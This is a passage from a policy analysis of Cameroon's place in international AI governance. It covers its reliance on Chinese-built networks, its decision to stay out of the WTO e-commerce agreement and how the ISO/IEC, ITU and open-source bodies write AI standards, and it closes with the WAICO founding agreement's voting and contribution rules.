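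The two events look like a balancing act between Washington and Beijing. The wider list of partners is less tidy.

| Area | Partner | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre backbone, two submarine cables | Huawei and Chinese state lenders | In use |
| Network expansion and digital public services | World Bank | Project under way |
| Data centre and cloud in Douala | ST Digital, Cameroon | In use; wider role under discussion in 2025 |
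| Government cloud, mobile payments, network upgrades | Ethio Telecom, Ethiopia | Three-year framework agreement, December 2025 |
| Satellite connections | Avanti, Britain | Talks, April 2026 |
| Digital training academy | Canada-Africa Chamber of Commerce delegation | Talks, June 2026 |
| Cloud, satellites, AI | Amazon Web Services, United States | Talks, July 2026 |

*Cameroon Eyes AI-Driven Future* (Hilton, 2026) reports on the training academy. In October the minister also led a delegation to the Global AI and Digital Summit in Seoul, which the World Bank organised with two South Korean ministries.

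Having many suppliers makes a country safer only if one can replace another. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, through bankruptcy, sanctions or a payment dispute, and failures are independent. A service that can run on either of two suppliers loses both in about one year in 400. A service that needs three suppliers, such as one each for the cable, the cloud and the AI model, stops in about one year in seven (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%).

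Cameroon's arrangements look more like the second case. A contract with AWS would add an American cloud but leave the largely Chinese-built network as it is. Satellite links from Avanti could replace some of the fibre in remote areas, but hardly the backbone. Ethio Telecom is a less independent alternative than it seems, because the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE built most of its network.

The talks still have some value, because Camtel can use an American offer to get a better price from a Chinese supplier, or the reverse, without signing it. This works only if switching suppliers would be affordable, and switching is expensive once a government has years of data in one company's format and staff who know only that company's equipment.

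The ministry and Camtel are probably each accepting the meetings they are offered rather than following a deliberate policy. The strategy calls for stronger international partnerships, and the minister has named foreign dependence as a problem, but no published document limits what one supplier may provide or requires contracts that allow the government to leave. The ministry itself reports fragmented initiatives and gaps in coordination, and says that its mechanisms for consulting others are "not yet effective". Accepting these meetings is reasonable for a country with little money, but it does more to widen Cameroon's contacts than to reduce its dependence.

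### The trade agreement that Cameroon hosted and did not join

Hosting the World Trade Organization's ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 gave Cameroon an unusual chance to influence international digital rules. On 28 March, 66 members decided to bring an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves, because the full membership could not agree to add it to the WTO's rules. The WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026) presents the agreement as the first baseline set of global rules on digital trade.

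Cameroon was not one of the 66 participants in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The only African participants it lists are Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, The Gambia and Mauritius. The agreement takes effect once 45 members have formally accepted it. Its sponsors are aiming for mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

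Cameroon took part in the negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*, and then declined to endorse the resulting text. The complaint about standards "set without its voice" therefore does not fit this case.

The government does not appear to have explained why. Customs revenue is one likely reason. Since 1998 WTO members have agreed, through temporary renewals, not to charge duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. The new agreement makes this ban permanent among its parties, subject to review after five years. Digital Business Africa's *WTO, E-Commerce and MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) explains that customs duties are an important source of public money in many African countries, and that goods once shipped physically are now delivered as files. But the agreement still permits internal taxes, and Cameroon has charged VAT on sales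 through foreign online platforms since 2020, so the loss of revenue might be modest.

In the article, the Cameroonian publisher Beaugas-Orain Djoyum advised the government before the conference to stay open to the agreement without hurrying to join, and to put the WTO's general work on e-commerce first. Ministers did roughly this, whether or not they had read the article. As the conference's host, Cameroon also had reason not to take sides, because India, South Africa and Indonesia had reservations about the agreement.

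Staying out does Cameroon little harm for now, at least on AI. The agreement excludes government procurement, so it would not affect the hospital's tender, and the negotiators dropped proposals on source code and the free flow of data across borders, which matter more to AI companies. The agreement also creates no obligations for countries outside it. But its parties will run the committee that oversees it and review its rules, and Cameroon will have no vote there unless it joins.

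### Whom the minister speaks for

Libom Li Likeng asks for a voice for Cameroon on behalf of its government, and many Cameroonians have reason to doubt that their government speaks for them.

In January 2017 the government cut off the internet for 93 days in the Northwest and Southwest, the two mainly English-speaking regions, during protests against the use of French in their courts and schools. Some programmers in Buea, the centre of the country's start-up scene, travelled to a village across the regional boundary to get online. The order to restore the connection in April went to Camtel through Libom Li Likeng, who was already minister of posts and telecommunications. Later that year the government blocked social media in the same regions for several months. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet traffic, recorded another disruption in October 2025, during unrest over the presidential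 election, though traffic data alone cannot show who caused it.

The Cameroonian AI researcher Samuel Ngombi Oum has also criticised how the government prepared its AI strategy. In *Ancrer l’IA en Afrique*, he called the July 2025 consultations a symbolic exercise in political legitimation. He wrote that few if any recognised AI academics were among the people leading such strategies, and that research funds and computing power were almost non-existent. He wanted a national research fund and accessible computing before more conferences. The OECD entry lists expert, stakeholder and public consultations, but the government could have held these and still ignored specialists' advice.

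Ngono made a milder criticism in the government's own newspaper in November 2026. In *Pour une gouvernance éthique publique de l’intelligence artificielle au Cameroun*, he argued that officials should answer five questions before they use an AI system: why they need it, what data it relies on, what risks it carries, who is responsible for its decisions, and how a person can appeal. He also wanted citizens, researchers and civil society to take part in the debate.

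Young Cameroonians are divided on AI, though the minister says adopting it is no longer optional. In a survey reported in Cameroun24's *Cameroun : l'IA pourrait rapporter 1 milliard de dollars à l'économie* (2026), 35.2% expected AI to bring mainly benefits and 36.6% thought it could do more harm than good.

The usual reply is that states are the members of most bodies that make international rules. The UN, the WTO and WAICO admit governments without first examining how they treat their citizens. Cameroon's member body in ISO is also a public agency. If other countries refused Cameroon a seat because of the shutdowns, people in Buea would gain no representation, and other governments that restrict the internet would keep their votes.

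The reply is a good defence of Cameroon's seat, but it does not show that the government's positions reflect what Cameroonians want. The government and its citizens probably agree on some subjects. A patient and a health minister both benefit if a supplier has to test its X-ray software on Cameroonian patients. They are less likely to agree on surveillance or police access to personal data. "Public order" was one of the three purposes the minister gave for a new legal framework, and the government used the same argument to justify the shutdown in 2017. Foreign negotiators could therefore support Cameroon on testing and language while opposing it on state control of networks. Cameroon's government could strengthen its claim by publishing its positions before a meeting and including independent researchers such as Ngombi Oum in its delegations.

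## ISO, IEC and ITU: the committees that write technical standards

To act on its minister's demand, Cameroon's government would have to decide where to send its engineers. Two groups write most of the formal international standards on AI. The first is SC 42, a joint subcommittee that ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, set up in 2017. The second is the study groups of ITU, whose members are governments. Technology companies also write their own standards, and governments have no seat in that process.

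### How SC 42 makes a standard

Each country's standards body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member receives the documents and may comment on them and attend meetings, but has no vote inside the committee.

The table follows the joint rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), which replaced several older sets of rules on 5 October 2026. Rossi (2026) announced that date in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

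| Stage | Time allowed | Needed to move on | What Cameroon could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and at least five of those in favour name experts | Propose a standard; vote, if a participating member |
| Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group | Write text, if a participating member with an expert in the group |
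| Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus of the participating members, as judged by the chair | Comment |
| Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Vote and comment |
| Final draft | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds | Vote yes or no |

Committees with 16 or fewer participating members need experts from only four countries. The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree. An enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the final vote within three years, though it can extend the deadline once, by up to a year.

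Every national standards body may vote on the last two drafts, even if it has never joined the committee. Cameroon is a full member of ISO, so it already has a vote on every AI standard that SC 42 produces. A vote from outside the committee counts only towards the limit on negative votes, so it can help block a text but cannot help it reach the two-thirds majority.

That limit gives countries outside a committee more power than they seem to use. In December 2020 SC 42 had 31 participating members, according to ISO. If all 31 had voted for a draft, 11 other countries could still have stopped it, because 11 of 42 votes is just over a quarter. More than 20 African countries are full members of ISO. But each of the 11 would have had to give technical reasons for its negative vote to count, and a defeated draft usually goes back to the same committee for revision.

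Consensus is a weaker requirement at ISO and IEC than in diplomacy, where one government's formal objection can hold up a text. The two bodies define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whose opposition counts as important and must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may proceed if they fail. The "consensus-based" standards that China's Chair's Statement called for in Shanghai would therefore give a small country less say than the term might suggest.

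### Where a delegate could have changed ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's working group on foundational standards developed ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems. The enquiry draft went to national bodies in 2022, and ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. They followed the older rules, which set the same thresholds for the last two votes as the newer ones.

The group was not free to write the whole text, because ISO's management standards share a common structure and much of their wording, including clauses on leadership, planning and internal audits. Most of the AI-specific material is in the annexes, which list 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, a system's effects on people, and information for users.

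Suppose a Cameroonian delegate had wanted suppliers to tell customers which patients they had tested a product on and how to adjust its threshold. This would have helped the hospital in Yaoundé with its X-ray software. The delegate's chances would have changed at each stage:

- At the proposal stage, Cameroon could have asked for the scope to include the needs of organisations that buy AI. A later expansion of the scope takes a two-thirds vote.
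- In the working group, an expert could have offered a sentence for the control on information for users and defended it in the discussion. This was the best opportunity, because the other experts had not yet settled the wording.
- Cameroon could have sent the same sentence as a written comment on the committee draft. The committee would have had to respond, but could have refused.
- On the enquiry draft, Cameroon could have voted against and given the missing sentence as its reason. One vote would hardly have mattered without allies.
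- On the final draft, it was too late. The committee files technical comments at this stage for a future revision.

Even complete success would have had a limited effect. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can leave out controls if it justifies doing so, and the hospital would still have needed someone to adjust the threshold. But the hospital would have had a better chance of getting the information it needed from the supplier.

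The next opportunity is the standard's periodic review, probably around 2028. A delegate who joins the working group before then could propose the sentence as part of a revision.

### Who runs the committee

According to ISO, the American standards institute ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab is the chair until the end of 2027. The secretariat prepares drafts and agendas, and works with the chair and the project leader to propose how to handle comments from countries. The secretariat and the chair must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. But the chair decides whether there is consensus, and an engineer who disagrees has to persuade the committee or appeal.

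The rules limit a chair to nine years in total. Diab already held the post when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 presented its early work, so another extension looks unlikely. The secretariat nominates the successor, and the parent committee must approve the choice by a two-thirds vote. The rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. The central office asks for a nomination a year before a term ends, which for Diab's post is about now.

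Convenors, who lead the working groups, have more influence over the wording than the chair does. In SC 42's first years, convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China led its five main groups. Convenors serve terms of up to three years and can be reappointed without limit, but the committee must invite other candidates each time. A country like Cameroon could more realistically win this post than the chair, once one of its experts has spent a few years in the group.

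SC 42's membership grew quickly, from 22 participating members in its early slides to 31 by December 2020, when it also had 16 observing members. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was an early participating member, so a Central African country without a large AI industry could join. Cameroon's status is unconfirmed, but a national body can join a committee, leave it or change its status at any time by notifying the central office.

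Staying a participating member is harder than becoming one. A member that fails to vote on a ballot, or that misses two meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work, gets a reminder and may lose its status. But abstentions count as taking part, so a country could keep its place for years by abstaining on everything and still appear fully represented in a regional count of members.

Organisations can take part in SC 42 as well as countries. The committee has 25 partner organisations in category A, the highest category, which can name experts to working groups and propose new standards but cannot vote. At least eight are European bodies, including the European Commission, and none is African. The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an intergovernmental body in Nairobi, appears to meet the conditions for category A because it is a non-profit regional organisation with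 relevant expertise. Two-thirds of the participating members voting would have to approve its admission. An ARSO expert could then speak for several countries that cannot each afford to send their own, though those countries would first have to agree on what the expert should say.

### What a year of participation would cost

Cameroon's ISO membership gives it a vote, but its power to draft standards depends on having a good engineer in the working group, which costs money every year. ISO charges no separate fee for joining a committee. The following estimate uses assumed prices and is meant only to show the scale of the expense.

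| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Two engineers at half time, €16,000 each for a full year | €16,000 |
| Travel | Two meetings abroad for each engineer, €3,500 a trip | €14,000 |
| Consultation at home | Meetings with hospitals, companies and universities | €5,000 |
| Other standards and language editing | | €3,000 |
| Total | | €38,000 |

Ten years of this would cost €380,000, or about 0.1% of the €380 million that Cameroon set aside for its digital programme this decade. ISO also sponsors some delegates from developing countries. Much of the work takes place online, so travel matters less than it used to, and Yaoundé is in the same time zone as Geneva in winter.

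SC 42 works in English, which is a serious disadvantage for delegates who must argue about the difference between "shall" and "should" in a third language. Cameroon is better placed than most of its neighbours because English and French are both official languages there. The rules also recommend that the small groups that edit drafts include people fluent in each of the two languages, and a bilingual engineer is well suited to that work.

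Finding the engineers would be harder. A company can pay a specialist to follow one standard for three years, because the result affects its products. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as members of the American committee that prepares positions for SC 42, along with the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente and the tractor maker John Deere. Cameroon has no equivalent of Nvidia, but it has hospitals, banks and a telecoms company that buy AI systems and know where they fail. A national committee drawn from these organisations could tell a delegate what to ask for.

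### How ITU differs

Cameroon's government represents the country at ITU. Each member state has one vote at the conferences that elect the agency's leaders and set its programme, so Cameroon's vote counts as much as China's or America's. In November 2026, member states re-elected Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*).

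Study groups write the standards, which ITU calls Recommendations, and equal votes matter less there. Companies and universities can join as paying members and submit much of the text. A purely technical draft normally goes out for a few weeks of comments and takes effect if nobody seriously objects. A draft with regulatory implications needs more support from governments, and a single member state can block it at the final meeting. Even a small delegation can therefore stop such a draft if it notices the text in time.

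ITU has published or is developing more than 470 AI standards and related publications, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The figure includes drafts, so it is not comparable with the 58 standards ISO lists for SC 42. Most of the report's examples concern telecom networks, video and audio, or security, including ways to identify AI agents. ITU also runs an initiative to promote standardised guidelines for AI in health, which is closer to what the hospital in Yaoundé needs.

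ITU has long recognised that developing countries are less able to use its standards and to help write them. It calls this the "standardization gap" and runs a programme to bridge it with training, fellowships and regional groups. ITU's *Memorandum of Understanding and Cooperation Agreements* lists a 2018 arrangement for this purpose with the African Telecommunications Union (ATU), through which African governments prepare common positions. A 2019 agreement with ARSO has the narrower aim of promoting the use of ITU standards with African requirements in mind. Under a third agreement, ITU and a Chinese research academy help developing countries implement standards.

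Using a standard and writing one require different skills. An engineer who has learned to install equipment that follows a Recommendation may still not know how to get a paragraph into the next version. Recent results are also hard to judge. A Japanese-funded project on AI and standards trained 253 people from 16 Asia-Pacific countries in 2025, but a better measure would be how many of them submit a proposal to a study group within two years.

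Egypt has shown that a developing country can initiate a resolution at ITU. It proposed one on AI for the agency's development sector, answered other governments' concerns and helped bring them to consensus, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Egypt will also chair a study group on digital transformation until 2029. The resolution requires ITU to provide technical assistance, which places few demands on anyone who might have objected. Agreement on a requirement for AI companies would have been harder to reach.

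### The AI decision in Doha

ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. The 2026 conference ended in Doha on 27 November, with 179 of 194 member states attending and 158 signing the final documents, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reported that governments agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills.

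Before Doha, ITU's member states had disagreed about Resolution 214, which sets out ITU's work on AI. The resolution began in 2022 with proposals from the United States and Canada and from European governments. For Doha, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout and barring ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes the five other proposals as modest. They came from the ATU, European administrations, Australia, the Arab states, and China with India and Viet Nam.

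ITU has restricted the provisional final text to authorised users, so the public does not know who won. The published priorities still refer to "AI" but contain nothing on governance or ethics. That could mean a partial American success, or only that ITU has always concentrated on networks. Either way, the support for AI standards is useful to Cameroon because ITU's staff now have a mandate to help if the government asks, though the decision places no duty on any company.

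### Do Chinese proposals win African votes?

There is little evidence for a common worry among Western officials, that African governments support China at ITU in return for loans and equipment. At a 2012 treaty conference in Dubai, 89 governments signed new telecommunication regulations, including China, Russia and many African states, while 55 did not, including the United States and most of Europe. African states were also split, since Kenya did not sign. The vote was about how far governments should regulate telecoms and the internet, and an African ministry that controls its national telecoms operator had its own reasons to want a larger role.

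A few years later the Chinese company Huawei proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Any African support it had was not enough for ITU to adopt it. Chinese companies have had more success with technical standards, such as those on video surveillance. These standards usually pass without a recorded vote, so it is hard to tell support from indifference.

The proposals for Doha offer more recent, though limited, evidence. China submitted its AI proposal with India and Viet Nam, while African governments submitted their own through the ATU. The two texts may well have overlapped, but African governments had worked out a position of their own before the conference began.

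For Cameroon, the commercial relationship with Huawei probably matters more than the vote. Huawei built much of the country's network, and its engineers attend ITU study groups in large numbers. A ministry with no staff to read a draft standard may ask its supplier to explain it.

### Standards that companies write

Projects without national delegations now produce AI standards the fastest. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software, launched the Agentic AI Foundation to manage tools and rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which specifies how an AI system connects to databases and other software. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later donated it to the foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed the other initial projects,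 and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the founding members.

The protocol went through four versions in about its first year, while an ISO project may take three years to reach its final vote. By the time a formal committee agrees on a definition of an agent, thousands of companies may have built products on the protocol. ITU's study group on security is already working on trust and identity for agents, and it will have to take account of what developers use.

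Governments have no formal seat in these projects, but individuals can take part directly. A programmer in Douala can read every proposed change to the protocol, comment on it and submit changes without a visa or the backing of a national standards body or minister. This is easier than joining an SC 42 working group. A small group of maintainers decides which changes to accept, and most people in such posts work for companies that can pay them to do it. The foundation's largest members also sit on the board that controls its budget.

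Cameroon cannot formally appeal if the maintainers reject a change, but it would not need 11 allies to get a good one accepted. A well-written fix from Douala for a technical fault, such as an agent that fails when a connection drops, may be accepted on its merits. A demand that suppliers store data in Cameroon would fail because it is political, and the government would do better to put it in a contract or a law.

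### Who starts a text: the robotics guidelines from Shanghai

On 17 July, the day of the minister's speech, another forum at the Shanghai conference launched the drafting of "Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence". Industrial embodied intelligence is AI that controls robots and other machines in factories. The guidelines would cover how these machines perceive their surroundings, plan, work together and interact with people, along with safety and ethics, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). The article names two speakers, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, but does not name the drafters.

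The organisers had therefore chosen the subject, the title and the main headings before most countries could have known that a text was under way. They started with what manufacturers need to modernise. A government in a country with few industrial robots might have started with how a small factory can repair a machine when the supplier's technicians are a continent away, or with what happens to the workers. Repair could still be added under the safety heading, but someone would have to propose it.

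The American and European proposals of 2022 shaped ITU's resolution on AI in the same way, so this is not peculiar to China. ISO's rules even encourage it. Whoever proposes a standard should try to supply a first draft and must nominate a project leader, and other countries then edit that draft.

The guidelines have no legal force and are not yet part of any formal process. However, China's standards body could submit the finished text to ISO as a proposal, or Chinese members could bring it to ITU, which has a new group on embodied AI. Countries would get a vote at that point, but the text would already have several years of work behind it. A government that cares about the subject should therefore ask the organisers now for the list of drafters and a place on it, which would also test whether the drafting is as global as the title claims.

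### Would more seats change the text?

Food standards offer the best test of whether paying for delegates to attend gives developing countries more influence. From 2004 to 2015 a trust fund run by the UN's food and health agencies paid for roughly 2,000 people from these countries to attend meetings of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards. Attendance rose, but many delegates came from countries without a working national committee or data of their own, and had little to contribute. Those who ran the programme evidently concluded that paying for attendance was not enough, because the successor fund, which began in 2016, mostly pays for building up countries' own food-standards systems.

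Money and seats do not guarantee influence, even for rich countries. *The New Global Rulers*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, surveyed American and European companies and found that European firms tended to do better in ISO and IEC, although American firms were at least as strong technically. European national standards systems were better coordinated, so companies heard about new projects early and took a common position. The survey left out developing countries, and its results may not apply where few companies follow standards at all. But if early information matters this much to a large American firm, it probably matters more to a ministry with five AI engineers.

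ISO 26000, a 2010 standard on social responsibility, is one case where many more seats for developing countries came with a different kind of text. Some 450 experts took part, from 99 countries, most of them developing countries. Brazil and Sweden jointly led the working group, and ISO paired leaders from richer and poorer countries in other posts too. Exporters in developing countries feared that foreign buyers would demand another expensive certificate. The published standard states that it is not meant for certification and that governments should not treat it as an international standard in WTO disputes.

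Other governments shared that fear, and ISO had ruled out certification before the drafting began, so the new members cannot take all the credit. India also voted against the final text and lost. But the developing countries had people leading the drafting as well as taking part in it, and they knew which clause they wanted. SC 42 has no comparable arrangement for pairing its leaders. Participating members could ask for one when the committee looks for its next chair.

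## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Cameroon and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO's members still have to write most of its rules, whereas at ISO and ITU Cameroon has to work within rules that other countries settled long ago. But China proposed WAICO, will host it and will probably pay more towards it than anyone else, so critics expect China to control it.

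### From proposal to signature

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation at the 2025 World AI Conference, on 26 July according to CGTN (2026). The proposal built on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023. There were few details at first. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

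Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. By mid-June 2026 the government was speeding up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and a month later the agreement was ready to sign.

The Chinese foreign ministry's official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among those who signed, but does not mention who drafted the text. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". If he is right, Cameroon joined on terms that another government had written. The next day, its minister complained about much the same thing happening with standards.

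Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to 第一财经's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), but he did not name the newest one.

### Who signed and who stayed out

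SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the full list of the first 37, counting Russia as part of Asia. SESEC is a project that posts a European standardisation expert to China.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
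| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

WAICO's signatories include many countries that earlier initiatives left out. A 2024 UN count covered seven of those initiatives, and only six African states were party to any of them. WAICO has 13 African signatories, so at least seven of them, including Cameroon, had been party to none of the seven.

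The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union are missing from the list of signatories. So are some of the most important countries of the Global South, including India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though one of them may be the unnamed 38th signatory. Thailand is not listed either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony the day after the signing. No Pacific island state had signed by the end of July.

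SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their actual share of the population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### What the agreement provides

Magliveras has published a detailed legal analysis of the agreement. The table follows his account.

| Article | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
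| 2 | Purposes | Make human-centred AI available to all; expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment; narrow the AI divide; address risks together |
| 3 | Functions | Match supply and demand among members; build capacity; align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards; cooperate on research and open-source AI; promote convergence with the UN's work; cooperate with other organisations. Civilian AI only |
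| 5 and 6 | Structure | A Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat; the Council elects a chair at its annual session, with regard to geographical balance, and may set up subsidiary bodies |
| 7 | Decisions | Two-thirds of members form a quorum; the Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of members present and voting |
| 9 | Finance | Annual contributions, donations that the Council approves, and income from projects |
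| 10 | Membership | Open to all states; the Council approves applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | At least one year's written notice; debts remain payable |

According to SESEC, the Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but this provision does not cover companies or civil society groups. They could presumably attend working groups if the Council's rules allowed it.

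WAICO's restriction to civilian AI excludes weapons, but police surveillance is civilian in the ordinary sense of the word. WAICO would probably cover the video system that Huawei supplied to Cameroon's police.

The function most important to Cameroon's demand is aligning technical standards, which means making existing standards compatible or persuading countries to adopt the same ones. Magliveras describes no procedure for writing new standards, such as ISO's sequence of drafts, comments and ballots. The Council could create one by setting up a subsidiary body.

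It is unclear whether the members intend to draft guidelines. In July 2025 Ma expected the organisation to start by doing so. A year later, SESEC listed WAICO's three priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. In November 2026 Guo emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Drafting seems to have become less important to China as the organisation took shape, perhaps because training and technology attract more signatures than guidelines do.

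### What WAICO can require of its members

WAICO can require very little of its members. They must pay an annual contribution, and a member that leaves must give notice and settle its debts. None of the articles Magliveras describes obliges a government to change a law, adopt a standard or let inspectors examine an AI system.

Magliveras nevertheless thinks that WAICO might one day produce binding rules on AI without a new treaty. That seems unlikely under the present text, which gives WAICO the functions of aligning, coordinating, promoting and sharing. An international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, and governments that want a body to make binding rules usually write that power into its charter. For example, the World Health Organization's constitution allows its assembly to adopt regulations on certain subjects, such as preventing the spread of disease, and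 these bind every member that does not reject them in time.

A voluntary WAICO text could still acquire legal weight, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base product regulations on relevant international standards. But WTO judges would first have to accept WAICO as an international standardising body, which must be open to all WTO members. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body found that an agreement countries could join only by invitation did not meet this test. WAICO's Council must approve new members, and membership is open to states, while some WTO members, such as Hong Kong and Taiwan, are not states. A government that relied on a WAICO standard could therefore lose a trade dispute over it.

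WAICO's members could have more effect by acting together in other bodies. More than 11 of the 37 are full members of ISO, which would be enough to stop a draft AI standard in the previous section's example. Their standards bodies cast these votes, not their foreign ministries, but a WAICO working group would be a convenient place to agree beforehand on the technical reasons for the votes.

The Council can also set conditions for WAICO's own services. Suppose the platform for matching supply and demand lists software that reads chest X-rays. The Council could require every supplier on the platform to publish the details about test patients and thresholds that the hospital in Yaoundé lacked, without any change in national law. Suppliers could refuse and sell elsewhere, so the condition would work only if the platform brought them enough customers.

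### How many votes decide

The following calculations assume that each country has one vote, as is usual in treaties of this kind. Magliveras mentions no weighting of votes by a country's size or how much it pays.

The Council may vote only if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", and the chair will probably have a large say in deciding when that is. One country's objection can therefore delay a decision but not prevent it.

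| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass a decision if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 29 members, a decision would take at least 14 votes, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. Magliveras puts the number at 13. With 37 members, 17 countries could carry a decision at a thinly attended meeting. That is 46% of the membership, so a minority could decide for everyone, including countries that often miss meetings.

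African governments could block any decision if they acted together. The 13 African countries among the 37 would be enough, as would the 10 African founders in an organisation of 29. They could also block decisions by staying away, because if 13 of 37 members were absent, the remaining 24 would be one short of a quorum.

Whether African countries would act together is far from certain. Kenya and South Africa have technology companies to promote, while Lesotho and Togo mostly buy technology from abroad. African governments have agreed on common proposals at ITU, but only after the African Telecommunications Union organised the preparation. Blocking a guideline would also be easier than drafting one and getting it adopted. With 13 votes, African countries could stop a guideline that ignored local testing of medical software, but to require such testing they would need a drafted guideline and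 25 votes.

China has one vote and would need 12 allies to block a decision and 24 to pass one. It has more formal power in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded, where it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to veto the most important decisions. At WAICO, China's Asian neighbours and Russia could provide the votes to block a decision, but passing one would always require support from another region.

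Abstentions could lower these thresholds, because "present and voting" often excludes countries that abstain. EU (2025), a note on treaty clauses, quotes the definition in the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, which counts only votes for or against. If WAICO used the same definition, and 10 of 25 countries at a meeting abstained, 10 votes would pass a decision for all 37 members.

The voting rules could produce odd results soon after the agreement takes effect, because only three countries need to ratify it. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would form a quorum and one could take a decision alone. One country could do so only if the other country present abstained. If both voted, they would have to agree, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. If all three attended and voted, any two could outvote the third, even China. But Magliveras is right to worry that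 an organisation with two or three active members would in practice be a bilateral arrangement. China would almost certainly be one of those members.

### Who pays

The Council will base each member's contribution on its class at the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The UPU has ten classes, from 50 units down to one, and a half-unit class mainly for the least developed countries. Cameroon is not on the UN's list of those countries, so it could expect to pay at least one unit.

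China could therefore pay at most 50 times as much as Cameroon, unless the Council adjusted the scale. China pays more than a thousand times as much as Cameroon towards the UN's regular budget, where contributions depend largely on national income. The UPU scale was probably convenient because it already existed, but it favours large economies.

For a rough calculation, assume contributions must cover €10 million a year, China pays for 50 units, Cameroon pays for one, and the other 35 members average four each. The total is 191 units.

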